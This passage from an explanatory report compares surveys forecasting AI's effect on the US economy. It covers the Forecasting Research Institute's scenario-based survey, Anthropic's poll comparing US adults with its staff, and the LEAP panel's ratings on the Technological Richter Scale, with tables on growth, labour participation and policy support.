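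The early links in the chain therefore have good support, though AI's exact contribution is uncertain. No one has yet shown that the feedback condition holds. It depends on whether each improvement arrives sooner than the last after allowing for growth in computing power, so a single estimate of research speed isn't enough to show it. A rise in the research-speed multiplier from 1.7 to 4 or more within a year, without a matching jump in spending on chips, would be strong evidence that the condition holds.

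The robot economy is still speculation. The new forecast date for a superhuman AI researcher also depends on no government or company deliberately slowing AI development.

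## Five groups forecast the US economy: the 2026 Forecasting Research Institute survey

Most of the forecasts so far come from people who chose to publish an argument, so they don't show how many people share each view. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. Karger and colleagues asked each group to forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, then assuming it would be slow, moderate or rapid. The typical respondent expected AI to improve a great deal by 2030 but the economy to grow at close to its usual rate.

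### Who took part

| Group | Finished the survey | Final sample | Where the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 90 | 69 | Publications, conferences and leading departments |
| AI industry staff | 30 | 27 | Companies that build or apply leading models |
| AI policy researchers | 27 | 25 | US think tanks and research institutions |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 38 | The researchers' existing contacts |
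| General public | 401 | 401 | An online platform for paid studies |

The researchers invited 4,866 experts and offered them $100 an hour, but only 3% finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. A much larger share of superforecasters took part, 38 of 54.

The economists who took part were younger and less often cited than the full group invited. About 60% worked in Europe, although the questions were about the United States. The researchers had also hoped to recruit famous economists, including Nobel Prize winners, but only two were in the sample. To partly correct for these imbalances, the researchers gave more weight to experienced economists and to those in North America.

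One of the superforecasters doubts that the industry staff were typical. Bayesian Investor's blog post *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) points out that only 30 of the roughly 2,200 AI industry professionals the researchers listed took part. It suggests that the people who expect the largest effects may have been too busy with their own work, which is plausible but only a guess. Anthropic later ran a more direct test by asking its own staff the same questions.

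The fifth group, called "the general public," did not match the US public in age. About two thirds of these paid online participants were aged 25 to 44, compared with roughly a third of American adults. They received a flat $30 or $40, so they had less reason than the experts to spend hours on their answers.

Many of their forecasts were also inconsistent. For example, one person might expect growth of 2% with slow AI progress, 3% with moderate progress and 4% with rapid progress, but 5% overall. The researchers asked experts to check answers like this, but not the public. They then dropped the contradictory forecasts that remained, so the public's growth figures come from 261 of the 401 people. Karger and colleagues treat the results for every group except economists as describing only the people who took part.

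### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

Each scenario describes what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances, for example in solar cells | Shortens years of research to months or days |
| Freelance programming | Does half of the jobs that take an expert a day | Does almost all jobs that take up to five days | Outperforms every human freelancer |
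| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept and edit as usual | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do so in any US home, as fast as a person | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |
| Self-driving cars | Can't yet drive everywhere | Drive anywhere a person can | Do so far more safely than people |

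In the survey, a capability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, whether or not anyone uses it. Respondents were told that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use. A respondent could therefore expect AI to outperform every paralegal by 2030 and still expect law firms to employ almost as many paralegals as they do today.

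Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts, looking back at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match. These are the averages, with industry staff and policy researchers combined as "AI experts":

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

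The groups gave surprisingly similar probabilities, and even the AI experts thought rapid progress was unlikely. Part of the agreement may come from the question, which showed respondents the averages from an earlier expert survey (30% slow, 48% moderate and 22% rapid). People differed much more within each group. For example, a quarter of economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

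### Growth and work

The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth. Each figure is an average over five years.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

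The overall growth forecasts are a little more optimistic than those of most institutions, which expect only about 2%. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' 2.5% forecast for 2025–29 with nine outside forecasts, and only the White House budget office's was higher, at 2.8%.

If AI progress is rapid, economists and AI experts together expect growth of about 4% a year in the late 2040s. That is close to the US average from 1951 to 1973, when the population was growing faster. Economists alone forecast 3.5%, which would still make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than their overall forecast would. No group's median forecast is close to 10%, let alone 30%.

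Although the median forecasts are lower, at least a quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s if progress is rapid, while three quarters of economists forecast 4.5% or less. Some respondents also considered much worse outcomes. One superforecaster gave at least a 10% chance that growth would be −100%, meaning the end of the economy. This forecaster thought that AGI would probably arrive by 2050, and that humanity would have a 40% chance of going extinct if it did.

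The researchers measured the effect on work using the labour force participation rate, which is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
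| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Labour force participation would fall even without AI, because the population is ageing. To separate the two causes, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecasts for rapid and slow AI progress. The economists expect participation, which was 62% in February 2026, to fall by 7 points by 2050 in the rapid scenario and by 2.8 points in the slow one. The difference of 4.2 points is about 11 million of the 270 million people aged 16 and over. The researchers round this down to "around 10 million lost jobs", though it is strictly the number of people who would have stopped working or looking for work.

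This estimate depends heavily on how the survey weights economists by experience and location. Without the weighting, economists put participation in 2050 at 58% if progress is rapid, not 55%, and the entire fall, including the part caused by ageing, is only 4 points. The weighting also lowers their growth forecast for the late 2040s from 4.0% to 3.5%. Karger and colleagues say at one point that the weighting has minimal effects, but these changes are as large as many of the differences between the groups.

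Economists expect the gains to be unequal. They forecast that if AI progress is rapid, the richest 10% of households will own 80% of US wealth in 2050, up from 71% in 2023. US wealth has not been that concentrated since the late 1930s. They also expect the median household's yearly income to rise in that scenario from about $81,000 to $100,000 after inflation, compared with $93,000 in their overall forecast.

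### Retraining, basic income and guaranteed jobs

The groups' forecasts are much more alike than their policy preferences. The researchers described six policies and how the government would pay for them, then asked whether the government should adopt each one as described or with minor changes. The table shows the share who answered yes.

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | General public |
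|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining: up to $25,000 a year for two years | 72% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of former pay for up to 18 months | 62% | 56% | 63% | 64% |
| Government AI programme costing 0.4% of GDP a year | 56% | 35% | 21% | 45% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37% | 35% | 40% | 48% |
| Tax on electricity that large AI users consume | 31% | 42% | 45% | 55% |
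| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 14% | 35% | 29% | 57% |

Retraining was the most popular policy in every group. The public and economists differed most on guaranteed jobs, which the public was four times as likely to support. Their support for basic income differed by only about 10 percentage points, which could be due to chance with so few economists in the sample, and neither group had a majority in favour of it.

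The public wanted more government action than economists did, even though it expected labor force participation to fall less. Economists expected guaranteed jobs to raise participation by 1 percentage point by 2030, more than any other policy, and by 2 points if AI progress was rapid. But many of them objected in written comments that the jobs would be unproductive and would draw workers away from better uses of their time. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about whether keeping people in work is worth these drawbacks.

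The wording also affects the results. The survey paired the basic income with a 15% value-added tax, so someone who liked the payments but not the tax might have said no. The question about support didn't specify a scenario. Some respondents wrote that a basic income would become inevitable if AI advanced rapidly, so more than the 37% of economists who want one now might want one in that case.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects

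Two people can disagree about future growth because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. A person's overall forecast combines both beliefs:

overall growth = (chance of rapid progress × growth if it happens) + (chance it doesn't happen × growth otherwise)

Suppose that two forecasters, Ann and Ben, both expect growth of 2% without rapid progress:

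| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Overall forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree about effects: Ann | 30% | 3% | 2.3% | |
| Ben | 30% | 8% | 3.8% | 1.5 points |
| They disagree about AI: Ann | 20% | 4% | 2.4% | |
| Ben | 60% | 4% | 3.2% | 0.8 points |

In the second case, Ben thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as Ann does, but their forecasts differ by only 0.8 points because neither expects rapid progress to change growth much.

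Karger and colleagues applied this idea to real forecasts. Respondents had given a low, a middle and a high forecast, both overall and for rapid progress. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and pooled the curves. They then divided the total variance, a measure of how spread out the pooled forecasts are, into four parts. These are the results for economists:

| Source of the spread | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Participation, 2050 |
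|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure what will happen in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Economists disagree about what will happen in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist is unsure whether progress will be rapid | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Economists disagree about how likely rapid progress is | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from individual economists' uncertainty rather than disagreement among them. About 98% of their disagreement about growth is over what would happen in a given scenario, and 2% is over how likely rapid progress is.

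Simpler comparisons support the same conclusion. Economists who thought rapid progress relatively likely gave a median growth forecast of 2.6% for 2025–29, and the rest gave 2.2%. In February 2026, economists on the institute's repeated panel gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, twice as high as in this survey, but their growth forecasts were similar.

Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. After comparing published forecasts, he wrote that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, most forecasters would accept similar economic reasoning if they agreed on how capable AI would become. The gap between Acemoglu's forecast and Korinek and Suh's illustrates this, because they assume very different levels of AI capability.

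The survey is a fairer test in that everyone considered the same scenarios, but several features of its design make disagreement about AI look smaller than it is.

The most serious problem is a mismatch in dates. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast runs from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, so it ends almost a year before AI has to reach the level described. Most of 2025 was already over when the survey began. Even someone who expected rapid AI progress to transform the economy in 2031 could therefore forecast nearly ordinary growth for this period.

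The scenarios don't describe AI after 2030, which creates a different problem for the later forecasts. Bayesian Investor expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress before then was moderate or rapid. Two economists wrote that the level of AI in 2030 would make little difference to its level in 2050. If one person expects AI to stop improving in 2031 and another expects superintelligence by 2040, the calculation treats their disagreement about AI progress as one about economic effects.

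The calculation also combines slow and moderate progress into a single category, even though economists disagreed more about the slow scenario than about the rapid one. Separating the two probably wouldn't change the result much. Economists expected growth of 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress, so separating them would raise the share due to AI progress from 0.3% to roughly 1% to 2%, still far below the share due to effects.

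The calculation also counts some disagreement about other things as disagreement about AI's effects. For growth up to 2030, about two thirds of the disagreement about effects comes from the combined slow and moderate category, where economists' forecasts also depend on their views about trade wars, immigration and an ageing population. Counting only the rapid scenario lowers the share attributed to effects from 16.1% to 5.6%.

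Finally, the researchers capped growth at 10% so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate. The cap is sensible for describing a typical economist, but it removes most of the difference between someone who expects 10% growth and someone who expects 30%, which is the kind of difference Cunningham was trying to explain.

The survey shows that most of these economists wouldn't forecast explosive growth just because they became more confident in rapid progress by 2030. But it doesn't refute Cunningham's explanation of the much wider gap between academic economists and AI insiders. Testing that explanation would require scenarios that specify what AI can do throughout the period, including in the 2040s.

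### How seriously respondents took the rapid scenario

In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer, customer service agent, paralegal and administrative worker by 2030, and robots can do the housework in any home. Economists nevertheless expect business and analytical industries, such as finance and information, to employ 20–21% of the labour force in both 2030 and 2050, close to today's 20.4%. They forecast unemployment of 6% in both years.

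They also expect people to work 38% of their hours in 2050 without generative AI, 20 years after AI would have become as cheap and reliable as a professional at most of the work. When economists ranked occupations by expected job growth up to 2030, their answers showed no statistically clear difference if they assumed rapid AI progress.

These forecasts may not be mistakes. In their written explanations, economists mentioned the decades it took for electricity and personal computers to raise productivity, and shortages of chips and energy. Some thought rapid progress might cause social unrest, which would reduce growth. The instructions explicitly allowed for slow adoption, and anyone who holds the normal technology view would expect it.

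Slow adoption explains the forecasts for 2030 well, but those for 2050 less convincingly. The blogger Bayesian Investor argues that the usual models of how technology spreads hardly apply once AI can start and run companies almost by itself, and suspects that most respondents didn't consider how such AI would affect its own spread. Respondents may also have assumed that progress would stop soon after 2030, which would spare them from making strange predictions.

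The blogger's own forecasts show how differently someone can read the same description. On the institute's repeated panel, they gave rapid progress a 49% chance and forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. They think many of the survey's forecasts are about ten times too low. This is one superforecaster's opinion, and the superforecasters' median forecast for the late 2040s was 2.5%.

Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have relied too much on the past, since the survey displayed historical data prominently beside each question. A chart showing decades of growth at around 2–4% makes a forecast of 3.5% look high and one of 15% look like a mistake. The researchers also asked experts to check any growth forecasts above 30%, but experts could keep them if they were intentional.

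The five-year averages also make the forecasts look more cautious than they are. Average growth of 3.3% from 2025 to 2029 could mean 2% a year for three years and then 5.3% a year for two. An economist who gave that answer might have taken the rapid scenario seriously. The forecasts for the late 2040s are therefore better evidence that respondents either discounted the scenario or believed in very strong bottlenecks. The survey had no question about how much of the work AI would be doing by itself, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

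### What AI could do by December 2026

Less than a year after the survey ended, AI has already passed parts of the slow scenario:

| Description | Scenario | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert a day | Slow | Probably met: AI often finishes software tasks of this length or longer |
| AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems | Slow | No longer true in mathematics, where AI has solved famous open problems |
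| AI does almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days | Moderate | Partly met: agents have completed some much larger projects, but not reliably enough |
| Self-driving cars can go anywhere a person can drive | Moderate | Not met |
| AI shortens years of research to months or days | Rapid | Met for some problems in mathematics, but not for new medicines or materials |
| Robots can do the housework in any home and fix the plumbing | Rapid | Not met |

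The scenarios assume that programming, research and robotics will advance roughly together, but so far they haven't. A panel in 2030 might have to choose between a scenario that greatly understates AI's ability in mathematics and one that greatly overstates its ability in plumbing. Many respondents expected this unevenness, and Karger and colleagues report that those who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

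The average economist gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, which now looks too high for cognitive work. But correcting it would barely change their growth forecast. Combining the economists' average probabilities with their median forecasts for each scenario gives:

(0.39 × 2.0%) + (0.47 × 2.6%) + (0.14 × 3.3%) ≈ 2.5%

If they ruled out slow progress and kept the relative odds of the other two scenarios, they would give moderate progress a 77% chance and rapid progress a 23% chance. Their growth forecast for 2025–29 would then be about 2.8%. Even if they were certain of rapid progress, it would be only 3.3%.

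## The same questions put to US adults and Anthropic staff

The Forecasting Research Institute described future AI systems to its respondents and asked them to forecast growth. Economists at Anthropic instead asked people what AI will be able to do and how much time it will save, then calculated how fast the economy would grow if those people were right. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put mostly the same questions to US adults and Anthropic staff. The staff's answers implied about three times as much growth in 2030 as the public's.

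### Who answered

| Group | People | Date in 2026 | People whose answers went into the growth calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 10,980 | 11–23 August | 3,259 |
| Anthropic staff | 1,334 | 9–12 August | 1,093 |
| Visitors to Anthropic's website | 23,075 | 48 hours from 9 September | 23,075 |

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the study and its appendix, describes how the two groups were polled. The polling company Morning Consult recruited the US adults through an online panel, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the US population by age, sex, race, education, region and income. Half of the adults answered about 2027 and half about 2030. Anthropic staff from every department took an internal poll, which covered only 2030.

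The website visitors came from 146 countries and took a shortened version as a quiz. They are the largest group but the least informative, because they had all chosen to visit an AI company's website in the two days after it published a new economic model.

### What each group expects

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
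| Average share of their own work that AI could do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI could do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| AI cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less | 26% | 59% |

The two middle rows cover only adults with jobs, and the last row only adults who use AI at work.

The questions covered five kinds of belief: capability, adoption, autonomy, time saved and re-employment.

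#### Capability

The researchers asked US adults and Anthropic staff when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any company used it for that. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed about what it will be able to do later.

The gap between US adults and Anthropic staff over ordinary work probably matters more for growth by 2030 than their gap over Nobel-level discoveries, though the gap over discoveries is the most striking result. An AI that could do most of an accountant's job might affect GDP a great deal, while one brilliant discovery in physics would barely affect it.

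The answers about people's own work are also about what AI is able to do, though some journalists missed this. Sina's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), for example, says Anthropic's staff think AI will replace most of their work, but someone can believe AI could do 80% of their job and still expect to keep it.

Some of the gap reflects differences in the jobs people hold. Anthropic's model classes 62% of US employees as cognitive workers, whose tasks AI can affect. If everyone else had answered zero, cognitive workers would have to average about 45% to produce the overall average of 28%. The lack of non-cognitive workers, such as builders and nurses, at Anthropic could therefore explain up to 17 points of the 47-point gap. Anthropic also has many programmers, whose work suits AI unusually well, and this could explain some of the rest.

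People who use Anthropic's model Claude fall somewhere in between. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports on a survey of roughly 9,700 of them. About 33% said AI could handle 30–60% of their tasks, 14% said 60–90%, and 4% said it could do their whole job. The headline slightly overstates this, because the half it refers to includes everyone who answered 30% or more. The average is about 37% if we take the middle of each range and assume everyone else answered below 30%. Claude users apparently think AI can already do more of their work than US workers expect it to be able to do by 2030. Using AI may have raised their expectations, but people whose jobs suit AI are also more likely to use Claude.

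#### Adoption

The next questions were about how widely people will use AI. AI use already differs greatly between the two groups' workplaces. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 55% of workers don't use AI for work even once a month. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee.

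A brief from the Chinese outlet DoNews, *Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026), quotes economist Peter McCrory, who worked on both Anthropic studies, as saying the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy. If he is right, its staff are seeing now what other workers will see in 2028. But Anthropic is a young software company that builds the tools it uses and doesn't have to fit them around decades-old systems, so a hospital may be much more than a year and a half behind it.

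#### Autonomy

Respondents also said whether they expected AI to do tasks by itself or help people do them. In the model, this affects who earns the income more than it affects how productive the work is.

Anthropic's experience suggests that agents' autonomy has limits even where nearly everyone uses them. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) adds that the agents spend 80% of their time waiting for people to reply. If the six-to-one ratio includes this waiting, agents are active for only about 1.2 hours per employee hour.

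#### Time saved

Finishing a task in a quarter of the time makes a worker four times as productive on that task, a gain of 300%. The median gain in the trials that Bick and colleagues relied on was 25%. These results are compatible because the survey question was about tasks that AI is well suited to, and the workers in the trials used much older models.

However, people may remember their successes better than the times when AI failed and they had to start again. Anthropic cut an earlier productivity estimate by about half after accounting for tasks that Claude failed.

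Large time savings from AI are still uncommon. Lazer and colleagues found that only a third of workers use AI at least monthly and save an hour or more a week. The 9% who save eight hours or more account for over half of the hours saved. The average worker's experience with AI is therefore a poor guide to a skilled user's, and vice versa.

#### Re-employment

The last kind of belief was about how long someone who loses a job to AI will take to find another. In the model, longer searches raise unemployment, so more of the gain from automation is lost. With the public's typical answers, the model gives unemployment of around 5% in 2030, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030*.

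Among both US workers and Anthropic employees, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the relationship was almost equally strong in the two groups. Two US workers who disagreed by ten percentage points about how much of their work AI could do would typically differ in their unemployment forecasts by about as much as two Anthropic employees with the same disagreement.

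The researchers conclude that the two groups seem to have similar theories of the labour market but different experience of AI. This is plausible, but the evidence is fairly thin. Temperament could produce the same pattern, since someone who worries about AI may give high answers to both questions. And two people who agree that automation causes unemployment can still disagree about how much it will raise growth.

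### How the answers become a growth rate

For each person, the researchers used the answers as inputs to the model described by Korinek and colleagues. Roughly speaking, it works like this:

1. The answers about capability give the share of work that AI can affect.
2. Multiplying by adoption gives the share of work that people or firms actually do with AI.
3. Multiplying by the saving on each task gives the direct saving for the economy.
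4. Autonomy determines how much income moves from workers to the owners of capital, and so how much firms invest.
5. The time needed to find a new job determines how much output the economy loses to unemployment.

The five kinds of question don't cover everything in the model, so the researchers had to supply some inputs themselves, such as how many new human tasks appear for every 100 that AI takes over.

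Small differences in belief can produce large differences in growth because the first three inputs multiply. Two of Anthropic's ready-made scenarios show this:

- Substantial: 30% of tasks × 40% use × 36% saving = 4.3%
- Extreme: 50% of tasks × 60% use × 55% saving = 16.5%

No input even doubles, but the product almost quadruples. Growth in the final year rises from 5.4% to 15.4%.

The median US adult's answers implied economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, which would double the economy in about 13 years if it continued. The median Anthropic employee's answers implied 17.1%, which would double it in about four and a half years. The groups' forecasts overlap, since about 10% of US adults gave answers that fit the extreme scenario, according to Tom's Guide.

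박정환 reports that beliefs about how much time AI saves contribute the most to the gap. This is surprising, because most public arguments are about what AI will be able to do. The finding also makes the gap harder to classify as a disagreement about either capability or diffusion, because the time a lawyer saves depends on how good the AI is, how skilfully the lawyer uses it, and how much checking the firm requires.

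The calculation applies the same economic theory to everyone, so any gap in the results comes from different answers about AI and its use. It can't show whether the public and the staff disagree about economics, so it doesn't conflict with the finding by Karger and colleagues that economists disagree mainly about AI's effects. It does show that Cunningham's explanation for the gap between insiders and everyone else is possible, because different beliefs about AI and its use are enough on their own to triple growth.

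### Why the public's direct forecast is so much lower

When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, the median answer was 2.4%. The answers in Anthropic's survey imply more than twice that rate.

Much of the difference comes from comparing different periods. The 2.4% is a five-year average, while the 5.4% is growth in the final year alone, when AI's effect in the model is largest. By then, the public's answers make GDP about 8% higher than it would be without AI according to Korinek and colleagues, or about 10% according to Tom's Guide. Spread over five years, that is an extra 1.6–1.9 points a year. Adding normal growth of about 2% gives a fairer comparison:

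| | Growth in the final year | Average growth, 2025–29 |
|---|---|---|
| Public, direct forecast | Not asked | 2.4% |
| US adults' answers, in the model | 5.4% | 3.6–3.9% |
| Anthropic staff's answers, in the model | 17.1% | About 8% |

The average answer from Anthropic staff implies a slightly larger rise in GDP than the extreme scenario does. For the public, changing the period removes at least half of the gap, leaving 1.2–1.5 points unexplained.

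The model's treatment of investment could explain most of the remainder. In the substantial scenario, which the public's answers resemble, total factor productivity rises by only 3.1%, and most of the rest of the extra GDP comes from new investment. No one in the survey predicted this investment. Without it, average growth would be only about 2.6%, barely above the direct forecast. That figure is too low, because firms are already investing heavily in AI, but much of the result comes from the model rather than from the public's answers.

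The model also leaves out recessions and financial crises, which a person who forecasts growth directly may be allowing for.

The earlier survey showed past growth figures beside the question, which may also have lowered the direct forecasts. Anthropic's questions about tasks and time didn't come with such an easy reference point.

The two surveys also used different samples and took place at least six months apart, but the timing probably explains little of the difference in their results. In September 2026 Morning Consult repeated Anthropic's questions with 7,613 adults. The share who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%, the largest change in the survey, while implied growth rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%.

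The final explanation is that people hold beliefs about AI without working out what those beliefs imply for economic growth. Someone can expect AI to save a lot of time at work and spread to most offices, but still forecast growth of 2% because growth is usually 2%. Few people would multiply the time saved by how widely AI is used, or think about the investment that might follow.

Business executives provide some indirect evidence for this. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity at their own firms by 1.4% over three years and output by 0.8%. These executives help decide how quickly their firms adopt AI, and their forecasts are far below what the model calculates from the public's answers. They may have failed to add up their beliefs too,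 or they may know about obstacles that the public underestimates. Their answers also leave out any new companies that AI makes possible.

The unemployment forecasts suggest that people aren't just being cautious. The DoNews brief, which the outlet says was written by AI, gives the public's expected unemployment rate in 2030 as 8% and the staff's as over 12%. If people gave the 8% figure directly, it is well above the roughly 5% that the model calculates from their other answers. The public would then expect less growth than the model predicts but more unemployment. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a similar finding from an Axios poll, in which people expect AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs.

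The 5.4% is therefore best understood as what Anthropic's economists would forecast if they shared the public's beliefs about AI, not as the public's own forecast. The same applies to the staff's 17.1%, which may be even further from what the staff themselves would forecast. When asked directly, the AI experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast average growth of 2.5% up to 2030, whereas the answers of Anthropic's staff imply about 8%. Anthropic's staff may be more bullish than most, but a gap this large suggests that the method matters too. A better test would be to ask the same people for both their beliefs about AI and a growth forecast, then show them the model's result and let them revise either one.

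### How reliable the gap is

The adults had signed up to an online panel, so the survey leaves out Americans who don't use the internet. The researchers acknowledge that weighting may not remove every difference between panel members and other adults. People who take surveys online may be more comfortable with technology, which would make the true gap between the public and the staff larger than the survey found. The September survey shows that the results are stable, but because the same company asked the same questions, it doesn't show that they are representative.

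Missing answers are a bigger problem for the growth figure. On each question, between 12% and 21% of adults chose "don't know", and the researchers left those answers out of the results. The growth calculation needed a complete set of answers, so it includes only about 59% of the adults who were asked about 2030. If all the others had expected very little from AI, the overall median would fall to about the 16th percentile of the adults included. If they had all expected a great deal, it would rise to about the 84th. Neither extreme is likely, but "don't know" is a reasonable answer to a question about AI in 2030, and the 5.4% figure covers only people who were willing to guess.

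Staff could skip questions but couldn't choose "don't know", and the calculation includes 82% of them. This may make them look more certain than they would have in the public's version of the survey.

Anthropic also has a financial interest in the results. It polled its own employees, used its own model and published the study on 16 October 2026. Less than four weeks later, it began presenting its planned share sale to investors, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) now describes it as a $1 trillion public company. Investors who believe AI will produce growth of 17% a year would pay more for its shares, and any employees who own shares would benefit. People who choose to work at an AI company probably also had high expectations of AI before they joined.

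This isn't a good reason to dismiss the study. The researchers repeatedly note that the staff's answers are not the company's plans or official forecast, and a company would be unlikely to advertise its product by predicting mass unemployment. Two of the five authors, Jones and Korinek, are established academic economists. The answers about capability and time saved are good evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe, or at least of what they were willing to tell their employer. The growth figures need more caution because they also depend on the company's model. Other researchers could test them by putting the published survey answers into a model that Anthropic didn't build.

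## A repeated panel on AI's importance and arrival dates

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to track whether people change their minds as AI improves, which a single survey can't show. About once a month it sends the same people five or six new questions, and it sometimes repeats an old one. By spring 2026, experts and superforecasters expected AI to matter somewhat more than they had the summer before, while the public's expectations had hardly changed.

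### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Narayanan, who helped set out the normal technology view, co-wrote the paper.

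Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy, so most questions come with a rule for settling them later. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2040 in time to act on it, the researchers plan to identify who forecasts the next few years well, then look at what those people expect in the long run. It will take many years to learn whether those people's long-run forecasts are also more accurate.

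The number of experts who finished the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. The experts who joined also weren't typical of those invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about advanced AI, compared with 14% of invitees. Only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of invitees. The results barely changed when Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this, though weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences.

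The panel provides little evidence that economists and AI insiders disagree as groups. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of expert groups on 68 forecasts and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of the 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. But the groups are small, so this test could easily miss moderate differences. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel is weak evidence of what staff at the leading companies expect. Those companies' chief executives expect faster progress than the panel does. Amodei predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

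### The Technological Richter Scale

In its first survey, LEAP asked how important AI will be by the end of 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale from the writer Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*. The scale ranks technologies from 1 to 10 by their effect on society. It is logarithmic, like the earthquake scale, so each step up multiplies the impact, according to an explanation by Silver that Zvi quotes in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*.

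Panelists divided 100% among levels 5 to 10. The table shows their average answers in the eighth survey (April and May 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Level | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below: technology of the decade, or less | Credit cards, social media (level 7) | 30% | 34.5% |
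| 8: technology of the century | Electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 10: epoch-defining event | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Over nine months, experts' estimate of the chance that AI would reach at least level 8 rose from 63% to 70%, and their estimate for at least level 9 rose from 32% to 35%. The public's estimates in 2025 were 43% and 22%.

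Different people answered the two surveys, so part of the change could come from who took part. The average levels below include only people who answered both times:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

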